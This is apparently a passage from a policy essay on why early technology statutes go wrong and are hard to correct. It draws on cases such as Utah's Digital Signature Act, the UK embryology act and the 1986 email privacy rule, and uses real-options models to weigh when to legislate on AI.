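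### Utah's digital signatures

A digital signature, in the technical sense, is an encrypted code sent with a document, not an image of a handwritten name. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) explains it with an example in which Alice signs a document and sends it to Bob. Alice has two linked keys, a private one she keeps secret and a public one anybody can look up. Her software reduces the document to a short code, encrypts the code with her private key, and sends the result with the document. Bob's software decrypts the code with her public key and compares it with a code it computes from the document he received. If the two match, nobody has altered the document, and whoever signed it had Alice's private key.

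Bob still needs to know that the public key belongs to Alice, since a forger could publish a key under her name. A certification authority is a trusted body that checks people's identities and issues electronic certificates linking them to their keys.

Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act, the first comprehensive law of its kind, on 9 March 1995. It gave legal force to signatures made with an "asymmetric cryptosystem", which uses a pair of keys, and created a state licensing system for certification authorities. It rested on the assumption that people would do business online by getting certificates and signing with their own keys.

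Other governments quickly copied Utah's act. *Utah law making digital waves around world*, a report in the Deseret News, named Oregon, Hawaii, Washington, California, Georgia, Chile and Germany among the places that had used or were using the act as a blueprint. A state official told the newspaper that everyone now said the standard was in place, but Utah did not yet have a licensed certification authority. The first started work in November 1997, according to a mailing-list post by Jueneman (1997).

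Biddle criticized the Utah act while it was still spreading. One objection was that a consumer could face unlimited liability, while the act in effect capped what a certification authority might have to pay. Biddle's *Legislating Market Winners* (1997) also argued that such laws enshrined a business model that would not have developed by itself, and recommended laws that only removed specific legal obstacles to electronic commerce. Thomas Melling replied in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* that a legislature can avoid picking winners by writing default rules that people can change by contract. Such rules would have reduced the harm from a bad liability rule, but they would not have solved the larger problem in Utah, which was that few people used the system.

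Utah's legislators guessed wrong about who would need digital certificates. Online shoppers mostly typed in their card numbers, and the shops did not ask them for certificates. The cryptography was sound, and web browsers now use certificates to check that a website is genuine.

Utah's governor signed the repeal of the act on 10 March 2006, eleven years after the original, and it took effect on 1 May. The National Notary Association, in *UT Senate Bill 20*, says the act was repealed because the system had failed to catch on and because, from 2000, both federal law and a uniform state law treated all signature technologies alike. Utah had adopted that uniform law, so its statutes contained both approaches for six years. The scheme mostly burdened the people who had set it up and the governments that had copied it, while ordinary users could ignore it.

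### Early laws that lasted

In 2000 Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). Its main rule is that nobody can deny a signature or contract legal effect solely because it is electronic. Under the act, an electronic signature is any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record and adopts with the intent to sign. The act does not mention keys or certification authorities, and it limits the states' power to give one technology greater legal weight than others.

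That definition is still in force, and it covers clicking "I agree" or signing with a finger on a phone screen. It has lasted because Congress asked only whether a person can make a binding agreement without ink and paper, and the answer doesn't depend on the technology.

Neutral wording also left open how anyone can prove who clicked. The technology journalist Jon Udell was at first dismayed that E-SIGN gave no guidance on keys or authorities. He then decided that governments should not prescribe such things, but admits in *Utah's PKI experiment* (2002) that he kept changing his mind. The part of E-SIGN that does depend on the technology of 2000 has aged worse. Before a business can send legally required notices electronically, consumers must consent in a way that shows they can open the files. This requirement made sense when many people couldn't. Since 2020, several senators have proposed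 dropping it.

Broad wording can also cover more than its drafters expected. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned distributing any "technology, product, service, device, component" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Its drafters had in mind physical "black boxes" like those used to unscramble cable television. Pirates used free software instead, and courts held that the ban covered distributing the software and even linking to it. Winter and Bullock treat this as misspecification because it brought the act into conflict with freedom of speech. But the act was meant to stop people from breaking the encryption, and software could do that as well as a box, so the broad wording arguably served the act's purpose.

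Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 outlasted a mistaken definition it contained. The act regulates the creation, storage and use of human embryos outside the body through licences issued by a specialist authority. Section 1 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Parliament assumed, as almost everybody did, that an embryo could come only from fertilisation.

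In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, which they had cloned by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an unfertilized egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Parliament had tried to ban cloning in 1990, but it had banned replacing the nucleus in a cell of an *embryo*, and the Dolly method used an egg. So it seemed possible that nobody in Britain needed a licence to clone a human embryo.

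Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the campaign group ProLife Alliance, asked the High Court to declare that cloned embryos fell outside the act. The judge agreed in November 2001. Within three weeks, Parliament passed a short emergency statute making it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the Court of Appeal's decision in March 2003. Lord Bingham reasoned that the words about fertilization described when an embryo began to count as one, not how it was made. He concluded that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body and could not sensibly have wanted to leave some out. In 2008 Parliament removed fertilization from the definition and let ministers extend it by regulation as science develops.

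The judges in the *Quintavalle* and Rio cases both had to apply a definition that technology had overtaken, and they reached opposite results. The British judges were more willing to look beyond the literal words to the law's purpose, but the wording of the two laws also mattered. The British act didn't mention embryos made from an egg without fertilization, while the American act expressly excluded objects containing computer programs. Courts can extend a law to something it doesn't mention much more easily than to something it expressly excludes. Drafters who are unsure how a technology will develop should therefore be particularly careful about what they expressly exclude.

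More time would not have helped the British drafters much. A government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on embryo research in 1984, and Parliament debated the subject for six years before legislating. To avoid the mistake, Parliament would have had to wait until Dolly the sheep was cloned, leaving Britain without statutory licensing of embryo research or fertility clinics in the meantime.

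### A sample of failures

The table gives the dates for the five regimes whose assumptions failed.

| Regime | When the mistake showed | First correction | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | 1998, with the Rio | None | None |
| Nevada's driverless-car law, 2011 | 2011, before the definition took effect | 2012, by the agency | Amended in 2013 and 2017 |
| Supercomputer export limits, 1991 | By 1994 for the number, late 1990s for the measure | 1994, when officials raised the number | New measure in 2006 |
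| Utah's Digital Signature Act, 1995 | From about 1997, as few people took it up | 2000, when the state adopted a neutral law alongside it | Repealed in 2006 |
| UK embryology act, 1990 | 1997, with Dolly | 2002, by the Court of Appeal | Amended in 2008 |

The quickest first correction came in less than a year, and one law has never been corrected. An agency or a court usually corrected the mistake before the legislature did, but the export limits show that officials may correct the easy part of a rule and leave the rest. The uncorrected law had a definition the court considered clear, and it gave no agency the power to extend that definition.

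These cases are good evidence that legislatures make this kind of mistake, even when sensible people deliberate for a long time, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Winter and Bullock say that they chose their cases as representative of how rules become misspecified, and that they could have given many more. They also write that misspecification is frequent in the regulation of new technologies, but a list of failures cannot support that claim without a count of the laws that worked. They acknowledge that they did not compare new technologies in any depth with other fields. One of their examples suggests that acting early is not the only cause, because Congress wrote the current ban on unauthorized access to computers in 1996, when computers were hardly new.

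Lawyers tend to write about statutes that end up in court, and a definition that everyone understands produces few cases. The usual examples, such as the 1986 US statute on email privacy, are well known because they went wrong. Adding E-SIGN, which has lasted, does not correct this bias, since anyone looking for statutes that lasted can find some.

*Haste Makes Waste* (Sherry, 2002) makes a more careful comparison. It examines three legal questions raised by computers, two that Congress answered by statute and one that it left to the courts, and concludes that the courts did better. Sherry's explanation is that Congress is most likely to make mistakes when a fast-changing technology seems to have caused a crisis and the reasons for holding back are abstract. This describes the politics of AI quite well. But the comparison covers only three questions, and the courts may have been left with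 the easiest one.

Nobody seems to have done the study that would settle the question. A researcher would have to list every first statute on a new technology in some set of countries and decades, decide beforehand what counts as failure, and then follow each statute. Deciding what counts as failure would be the hardest step. All five regimes in the table failed if a wrong definition is enough, but if failure means serious harm, Nevada's law did not fail and Utah's probably did not either. The Audio Home Recording Act would count as a failure only if its purpose was to control copying.

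Such a study would also have to separate narrow statutes from broad ones. Most of these laws dealt with a single problem, so a bad definition of a car or a recorder did no damage outside that problem. The British embryology act comes closest to a comprehensive statute, because one definition governed research, storage and treatment. When the High Court ruled that the definition did not cover cloned embryos, they fell outside all of the act's controls.

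## Why are mistaken statutes hard to correct?

People often notice a mistake in a statute long before anyone corrects it, because amending a law already in force takes time and political effort and causes disruption. Congress has never changed the definition that kept the Rio MP3 player outside the Audio Home Recording Act, although everyone concerned has known about the problem since 1999.

### What makes an amendment expensive

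Mistaken statutes are hard to correct partly because an amending bill has to pass the same veto points as the original, meaning the stages at which one person or group can stop a bill. A US federal bill normally needs a committee vote and a floor vote in each chamber, the consent of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. The original often passed at a time of public alarm or enthusiasm, and there is seldom similar public interest in correcting it.

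Legislative time is also scarce. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end lapses. Members introduce thousands of bills, and only a few in every hundred become law, so Congress tends to put budget deadlines ahead of correcting a rule that works badly without making headlines.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky" and argue that the compliance work they create develops its own constituencies. Law firms, auditors and software vendors sell that work, so they may defend a law alongside the firms that have adapted to it. A company that has already paid for compliance may also not want newer rivals to escape the expense. This is plausible, but Dickinson and Frazier do not measure how hard such groups fight to keep a law, and many firms would gladly write off what they had spent to be free of a duty.

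Court decisions also make mistaken statutes harder to correct. Once judges interpret an unclear phrase, lawyers draft contracts around the interpretation and later judges follow it. The US Supreme Court is especially reluctant to overrule its own readings of statutes because Congress can change the statute if it disagrees. In 1964 the Court held that an inventor cannot collect royalties after a patent expires. Economists criticized the ruling for decades, but in 2015 the Court refused to overrule it in a dispute over a Spider-Man toy, partly because Congress had left it alone. Congress may see little need to act when courts are managing, so each can wait indefinitely for the other to fix the problem.

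A mistaken rule can spread beyond the jurisdiction that adopted it. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of a California flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard because manufacturers didn't want to make separate sofas for one state. To pass the test, they added flame-retardant chemicals whose health risks became clear only later. California switched in 2013 to a test that furniture could pass without the chemicals, and in 2020 Congress adopted the new test nationwide. A correction can spread the same way as the original rule when firms follow the largest market, but when legislatures have copied a statute, as several did with Utah's digital signature act, each has to correct its own version.

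### Email older than 180 days

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 shows how these obstacles combine. Its rules on stored messages require US investigators to get a warrant before they can make a provider hand over unopened email up to 180 days old, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For older email, the act lets them use a subpoena, a demand for documents that usually doesn't need a judge's approval beforehand.

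In 1986 storage was expensive, and people normally downloaded their messages to their own computers. The Intercept (2016) reported that Representative Kevin Yoder, one of the reform's sponsors, said Congress had assumed that email left on a server was "abandoned, like trash on a street corner". The House committee behind the 1986 act had compared old messages to business records that a company leaves with someone else. The rule made little sense once people began keeping years of email online.

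By April 2016 hardly anybody in Congress was defending the rule. Fortune (2016) reported that 315 of the 435 House members had sponsored the Email Privacy Act, which would require a warrant for messages of any age, and that the House Judiciary Committee had approved it 28 to 0. More than a quarter of the Senate had endorsed similar legislation. Two weeks later the full House passed the bill 419 to 0 (Fortune, *Email Privacy Bill Unanimously Passes U.S. House*, 2016).

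The Senate never voted on the Email Privacy Act. Next TV's *House Passes Email Privacy Act* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee held the bill over after members offered amendments that could have undone the compromise behind it. John Cornyn, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, had endorsed email reform, but his amendment would have widened the FBI's power to demand records of people's internet activity without a judge's approval. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed it again in the next Congress, and it stalled in the Senate again.

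The senators disagreed about what else to put in a bill that was likely to pass, but none of them was defending the 180-day rule. A popular correction attracts unrelated demands, so a mistake can stay in law even when almost everyone agrees that it is one.

Sponsors in both parties reintroduced the Email Privacy Act in 2026. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) went to the House Judiciary Committee on 22 May. The last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists for the Senate version is its 1 June referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where the 2016 bill had stopped. The 180-day rule has now been in the statute for forty years.

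The statute does less harm than that suggests, because the courts and the Justice Department have worked around it. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, requires a warrant for the contents of email, however old the email is. That decision binds federal courts in only four states, but in 2013 the Justice Department adopted a policy of getting warrants for email in criminal cases. The sponsors are right about what the statute permits, but investigators now use that permission much less. These workarounds have probably weakened the pressure on Congress to amend the statute. They also leave people relying on a policy that a later administration could drop and on a constitutional question that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided.

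The old categories fit newer services even worse. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the 1986 rules as "frozen in time" and notes that, under some readings, they also don't require a warrant for messages the user has already opened. It considers these exceptions even less suitable for artificial intelligence than for cloud storage.

### Changing a law in the European Union

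A member of Congress who wants to correct a statute can introduce a bill the same day. In the EU, with few exceptions, the proposal has to come from the Commission, even if it only amends or repeals an older law. Parliament and the Council must then agree on it. The Council normally needs the votes of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and it can amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes only by a unanimous vote.

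Even if every member of the European Parliament wanted to repeal the AI Act, they could not start the process themselves. Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal, but it may refuse if it gives reasons. Commission proposals usually become law, so the hardest step in the EU is getting a proposal, whereas most American bills fail partway through the legislative process.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay from autumn 2025, attributes the difficulty to the incentives of EU officials and politicians. The EU has a budget of about 1 per cent of its members' national income and no direct power to tax, so they make their careers by passing laws. Officials seeking promotion need a new regulation to point to, members of Parliament are glad to work on it, and national ministers like to be seen acting without having to fight interests at home. Repeal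 brings them no such reward, and it requires those who negotiated the law's details to admit that they were wrong. The essay's best evidence is that Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the Commission's original proposal, wanted to stop the act and either undo or substantially change what already applied, but could not.

This argument explains why laws are hard to repeal better than why they are hard to amend. An amending regulation is also a new law, and an ambitious official can take credit for it. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The Commission had to want that change, which fits the claim that it controls whether a law can be changed. But the amendment does not fit the essay's claim that the system has no mechanism to encourage self-correction. According to the essay itself, the Commission can reclassify some items under the act without a new law.

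The essay leaves out another obstacle to repeal. An EU regulation replaces many national rules, so repealing the AI Act would leave 27 countries free to write their own. A company that dislikes the act may still prefer it to differing national laws.

### Do agencies correct their rules any faster?

A legislature can try to avoid these problems by leaving the details to an agency. Whether this works depends on how easily the agency can revise its rules. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, and issues a final rule with a short explanation. People who object can then challenge the rule in court.

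In 1990 Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), used the word "ossification" to describe what had happened to agency rulemaking. The law professor Thomas McGarity developed the idea in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), arguing that added procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it. From the 1970s courts took a "hard look" at an agency's reasoning and sent rules back if the agency had not dealt with an important objection. Presidents required cost-benefit analyses, and Congress added requirements of its own. McGarity expected agencies to issue fewer rules, take longer, abandon more proposals, and turn to informal guidance.

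McGarity (2013), in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, told a Senate subcommittee that an agency that has endured the expense of writing a rule "has every incentive to leave well enough alone", because changing the rule means going through the whole procedure again. The EPA has seldom finished even the reviews of air quality limits that it must do every five years without a lawsuit.

For two decades, scholars supported the ossification thesis mostly with case studies. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) instead examined every rule that the US Department of the Interior proposed and opened to comment from 1950 to 1990. The department's agencies deal with subjects from endangered species to grazing and mining, and most of the main ones existed throughout the period. They matched proposals with 2,718 final rules and compared the years up to 1975 with the allegedly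 ossified years after.

| Department of the Interior | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | about 89% | about 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

The department also issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period. Only 17 of the final rules took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification as a serious or widespread problem was mixed at best. They suggested that some of the delay was worthwhile because agencies had begun to explain their decisions, whereas a typical final rule from 1959 stated only that the department had considered all relevant matters.

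The rise in volume is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the increase came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had been given a large new job by the Endangered Species Act of 1973, while the Park Service issued about a fifth fewer rules than before. An agency can issue many rules under a new statute and still be slow to revise its old ones.

In an earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Yackee and Yackee examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that procedural requirements did not generally slow rules down and may even have sped them up, though the effect weakened or reversed as proposals aged. Courts also seem to block fewer rules than McGarity feared. William Jordan examined 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the main federal appeals court for agency cases had sent a rule back, and found that in all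 but five, the agency recovered at least part of what it had wanted.

Administrative law professor Richard Pierce replied to the 2012 study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012). He praised the data but argued that they did not test the thesis, because Yackee and Yackee measured only the time after an agency published its proposal, when most of the work was already done. In a study of ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution, the agency had spent an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Applying that ratio, Pierce estimated that most of the Interior rules had taken six to eight years in total.

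That estimate is doubtful, because a rule on hunting or grazing may need far less preparation than one on toxic emissions. But the criticism is sound. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration put a rule on silica dust on its agenda in 1997, proposed it in 2013 and finished it in 2016. Workers waited nearly two decades for the rule, but counting from the proposal includes only about two and a half years of that time.

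Pierce also argued that the thesis was only ever about controversial rules with high stakes, roughly a hundred of the thousands that US agencies issue each year, and admitted that its supporters, Pierce included, had often described it too broadly. McGarity has conceded something similar. With that limit, the Interior data no longer count against the thesis, but it is largely untested, since Pierce accepts that nobody has systematically studied a large set of high-stakes rules. Pierce's other evidence is that the EPA met only 17 per cent of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. That could be because agencies are slow, or because Congress sets deadlines it knows they will miss.

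The clearest evidence that heavier procedure slows rulemaking comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has worked under two procedures. In 1975 Congress required the FTC to hold hearings, with cross-examination, before issuing most consumer protection rules, and it added further steps in 1980. Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, found that ten surviving rules from before the change took 2.94 years on average, while seven issued under the heavier procedure took 5.57 years. The FTC was much faster on subjects that Congress exempted from the heavier procedure, writing its children's online privacy rule in 190 days.

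Lubbers also timed nine amendments to existing rules under the heavier procedure, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring correction. The amendments took 5.26 years on average, and an overhaul of the franchising rule took ten. Revising a rule took the FTC about as long as writing a new one. The comparison is imperfect because Lubbers counted some amendments from an earlier announcement than the original rules, and Congress had specifically ordered the fast rules.

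The studies support a modest version of McGarity's thesis. American agencies can issue ordinary rules within a year or two of proposing them, though more slowly than before the mid-1970s. Heavy procedural requirements can double that time, and the most contested rules probably take much longer. Most rules on advanced AI would be contested, with wealthy companies on one side and alarmed campaigners on the other, so a legislature shouldn't assume that an agency will update them every year. The supercomputer export limits changed often, but they are a misleading precedent because American rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the usual notice and comment. Still, six to eight years is much shorter than the forty years that Congress has left the email rule in place.

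### The case for laws that are hard to change

Some of this difficulty is useful, because companies deciding whether to build a product and people deciding whether to trust it need to know what the law will be in a few years. McGarity wants rules to be easier to write, but warns that officials can issue informal guidance so easily that companies may not dare to base large investments on it. Dickinson likewise counts durability and stability among the virtues of the general law of fraud, contract and injury. Dickinson's objection to statutes that are hard to change is therefore that they lock in the wrong things.

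A company's compliance programme can be a reason to leave a law alone, but it can also keep a mistake in that law from being corrected. This is less of a problem with a young statute, and Colorado repealed its first AI act while it was still new. It also matters who has relied on the mistaken part. Ordinary email users never planned around the 180-day rule, so its survival protected only investigators who wanted to obtain emails without a warrant.

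The other argument for keeping statutes hard to change is that it limits the influence of lobbying. Dickinson holds that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because each has a great deal at stake while the public's losses are spread across many people. If so, they get another chance every time a legislature reopens a statute. The email reform suffered this way. Before the House vote, the House Judiciary Committee removed a requirement to tell people when the government had asked for their messages. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, complained about the change. Cornyn's amendment would then have turned the privacy bill into an expansion of surveillance powers, and the bill's sponsors preferred to leave the bad rule in place.

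Demanding procedure can protect a good rule in the same way. In 1981 the US road safety agency cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, which the car industry had opposed. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the cancellation was unlawful because the agency had not adequately explained it. Supporters of the ossification thesis blame the decision for confirming the "hard look" review that slows agencies down. But it also preserved the airbag rule, and airbags later became standard in American cars.

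## When is it worth waiting before making a law?

Mistaken statutes are hard to correct, so a legislature has a reason to wait until it knows more about what it is regulating. But people go without the law's protection in the meantime. A company deciding whether to build a factory this year or next faces a similar choice, because by next year it will know more about demand. Economists call the right, but not the obligation, to invest later a real option. Building now uses up that option, so a factory that looks profitable today may still be worth postponing.

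### Lawmaking as an investment

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) models when a legislature should delay making a law. A legislature cannot recover what it spent on a law that turns out badly, and the benefits are uncertain because the rule may not work or may go out of date. It can usually choose when to act. According to Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, the model favours delay when the cost of lawmaking is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be worth more later, and the rule would do little good in the short term.

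In an invented example with two periods, passing a law costs 6. The law has an even chance of fitting the technology. It yields 20 a period if it fits and loses 10 a period if it doesn't, so it yields 5 a period on average before the cost of passing the law. Both periods count equally.

If the legislature enacts the rule now and can never repeal it, the law is worth 5 + 5 − 6 = 4. Since this is positive, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend enacting it. If the legislature instead waits one period, and by then everyone can see whether the rule fits, there is a 50% chance that it does and the legislature gains 20 − 6 = 14 in the remaining period. Otherwise, it drops the bill and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 7, compared with 4 for enacting the rule now.

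The result can change if the legislature can repeal the law after one period, at a loss of A. The first period is worth 5 − 6 = −1. In the second, the legislature keeps a rule that fits and gains 20, or repeals one that doesn't and loses A. The expected total is 9 − A/2, which is more than the 7 from waiting when A is below 4. Once A reaches 10, repealing a bad rule loses as much as keeping it for another period, and the law is worth 4 again.

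| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enact now, no way back | 5 − 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Wait, if waiting reveals the answer | 0 | half of 20 − 6 | 7 |
| Enact now, repeal possible at cost A | 5 − 6 | 10 − A/2 | 9 − A/2 |
| Wait, if only enactment reveals the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is the amendment cost, and much of the disagreement about early AI laws is about how large it is. Mittenzwei, Bullock and colleagues (2011) argue in *Towards a Theory of Policy Timing* that governments introduce, change, drop and reintroduce policies all the time, although economic models often treat an adopted policy as permanent. Governments cannot, however, recover the cost of negotiating each change. Part of that cost is fixed in the paper's model, and part grows with the square of the change, so doubling the size of a reform quadruples that part. This fits the supercomputer export limits,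 where officials raised the threshold often but took years to replace the metric.

### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

So far the example has assumed that the legislature learns by waiting. Parisi and colleagues also extended their model to laws that produce information once they are in force. In the extreme case, nobody can tell whether a rule fits until a legislature enacts it. A legislature that waits has then learned nothing by the second period, when the law would cost 6 and yield 5 on average. It would drop the bill, so waiting is worth 0, and it is better to enact even an irreversible law immediately.

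Most real cases are somewhere in between. If waiting might either settle the question or teach the legislature nothing, its value is 7 times the chance that it settles the question, so it beats an irreversible law only if that chance is above four in seven, or about 57 per cent.

The chance of learning more about AI by waiting to make a law depends on the question. Outside researchers don't need a law to test whether a public chatbot gives dangerous advice. But they are much less likely to find out how often a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants, or what a developer's internal safety tests showed, unless a law requires someone to keep records or disclose them.

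Parisi and colleagues also account for politicians' impatience. Impatience alone need not produce early laws, because the cost of a law tends to come before its benefits. But politicians get credit on the day a bill passes, whether or not the law works. Suppose that credit is worth C to them. Enacting an irreversible law now is worth 4 + C to them, while waiting is worth 7 + C/2, since half the time there will be no bill. They will act too early whenever C is more than 6.

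### Vaguer rules as a substitute for waiting

A legislature can also act early with a less precise rule. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, treat a law's precision as a measure of its flexibility and show that waiting is worth more for precise rules than for vague ones. Obidzinski (2009) concludes that the less precise a law is, the shorter the delay should be.

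In the example, suppose a vague duty of care yields only 14 a period when the drafters were right about the technology, because firms and courts have to work out what it requires. When the drafters were wrong, it yields 0 rather than a loss, because judges can interpret it sensibly. Enacting it now is worth 7 + 7 − 6 = 8, slightly more than waiting to pass the precise rule. But if judges interpreted it badly and it lost 5 a period when the drafters were wrong, it would be worth only 3. So a vague rule is a good substitute for waiting only if the people applying it can be trusted to do it well.

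In *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Fon and Parisi model legal codes using Kaplow's point that detailed rules suit stable subjects with many cases. Their model gives no general answer on how detailed the rules should be when a subject is both changing faster and reaching court more often, because faster change favors less detail and more cases favor more. AI in hiring and lending may well be such a subject.

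### Harm that cannot be undone

In the example, a legislature that waits loses only one period of benefits. The loss is larger when the damage lasts. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) studied pollution policies, which involve two kinds of irreversibility. Society cannot recover the money that power stations have spent on cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait, but it also cannot quickly remove pollution from the air, which is a reason to act.

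Pindyck's illustrative policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. In ten years, society will learn whether the pollution does $10 or $30 of harm per ton each year, with equal odds. Waiting for the answer is worth $87 million more than acting now. If the pollutant breaks down half as fast, acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. According to Sims, the irreversible cost of the policy often matters more in such models than the irreversible damage, though Sims re-examines this for problems with a tipping point.

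Suppose, in the invented example, that going without the rule when it would have fitted causes a permanent loss of L. Waiting is then worth 7 − L/2, and acting early with repeal available is better when A is below 4 + L. If L is more than 6, even a law that cannot be repealed is better than waiting. L may be small when a company's software wrongly rejects someone for a job, because the company can compensate them. It is larger for a dangerous model that the developer has released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

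Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". Sunstein argues that when regulators face an irreversible loss of unknown size, they should be willing to pay for precautions that preserve the chance of preventing it, much as an investor might buy land with gold under it before knowing whether mining will be profitable. Option theory can therefore support early action as well as delay. But Sunstein also warns, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides. A rule that delays a useful medical system can lead to deaths that amending the rule later would not undo.

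### Technology that spreads while lawmakers wait

While a legislature waits to keep its options open, companies may expand the technology until it can no longer be kept small. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that can expand a technology but never scale it back. People learn about the technology's dangers both as time passes and as it expands. The firm may gain more than society if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly, so it tends to expand the technology too far.

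Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately learns. In each period, the regulator caps how far the firm may expand and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A firm with private bad news can stay below the cap without penalty, but no firm can exceed it. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman use a related model and find that society should adopt transformative technologies gradually while it learns about their risks. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology progresses faster.

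These are arguments for slowing the technology while people learn. To do that, a regulator would need legal power and a way to measure how far the technology has expanded. The arguments therefore support passing a statute early to give a regulator powers, but give little support for writing detailed rules into it.

Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, worries that a long delay will also create rich people "ready to capture future regulatory processes". By then, the legislature may know which law it needs but be unable to pass it. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that waiting settles the question, and a separate three-in-four chance that the legislature can still pass the law. Waiting is then worth just under 4, slightly less than a law that nobody can repeal.

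### How firms respond to the date of a law

Firms and citizens also plan around a law they expect. In Fagan and Khan's example of a sea wall, residents who expect the wall soon will stay and repair their houses, which makes the wall more valuable. If they expect it after the flood, they won't. Fagan and Khan find that the best date for a law is earlier when its success depends on this kind of preparation, although a wall built too early may be in the wrong place. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, which often isn't true of lawmakers and AI companies. A company that expects a strict law next year might prepare for it, or might hurry to release its product first.

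Uncertainty about a future law can also hold back useful investment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites evidence that uncertainty makes firms less responsive to new opportunities when their investments are hard to reverse. A hospital, for example, may put off buying a diagnostic system because it does not know what the law will require.

Passing a law that everyone expects to change does not remove this uncertainty. Pindyck points out that firms would probably delay some spending if they thought a policy might soon be reversed. In the invented example, suppose firms comply so little in the first period that the law has only three-fifths of its effect, good or bad. Passing the law early with the option to repeal it is then worth 7 − A/2, which is never better than waiting. Making a law easy to repeal therefore helps only if firms still take it seriously.

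### The finance argument against AI bills

Opponents of early AI legislation have adopted the idea of option value. In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators who wait can still act later, when they know where problems arise, so a new rule must be worth more than the flexibility it uses up. The International Center for Law & Economics made a similar argument to the White House science office. It recommended applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while agencies gather evidence.

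Their best point is that people already have some protection in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to court cases and the powers of consumer protection agencies. In the invented example, a new rule should get credit only for what it adds to existing law. If existing law already provides half the benefit of a rule that fits, the new rule adds only 10 a period. An early law that can't be reversed is then worth −6, while waiting is worth 2. However, a count of documents does not show how much of the benefit existing law provides, and the share must vary a great deal between, say, credit scoring and the training of the most capable models.

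ICLE cites commercial spaceflight as a precedent for waiting. In 2004 Congress largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety rules to protect people on board, except after a serious incident. Companies had to explain the risks to passengers in writing and get their consent, and the FAA still licensed launches. ICLE credits this approach with helping the industry grow. But space tourists agree to the risk, while people denied a loan by an algorithm may not know the lender used one. The precedent also shows how hard it is to stop waiting. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended it. The 2024 extension runs until 2028, although ICLE says the FAA now has enough flight data to write good rules.

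In finance theory, according to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, an option requires that the holder have a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. In practice, a legislature does not always have a credible right to act later. Congress has agreed for years that its rule on old email is wrong but has not changed it.

ICLE's other proposals would weaken the option further. It wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design and train AI models, while letting states keep their general consumer laws. That would itself be an early law based on a guess about which level of government should regulate AI. It would also remove evidence, since states can learn from the results of each other's laws.

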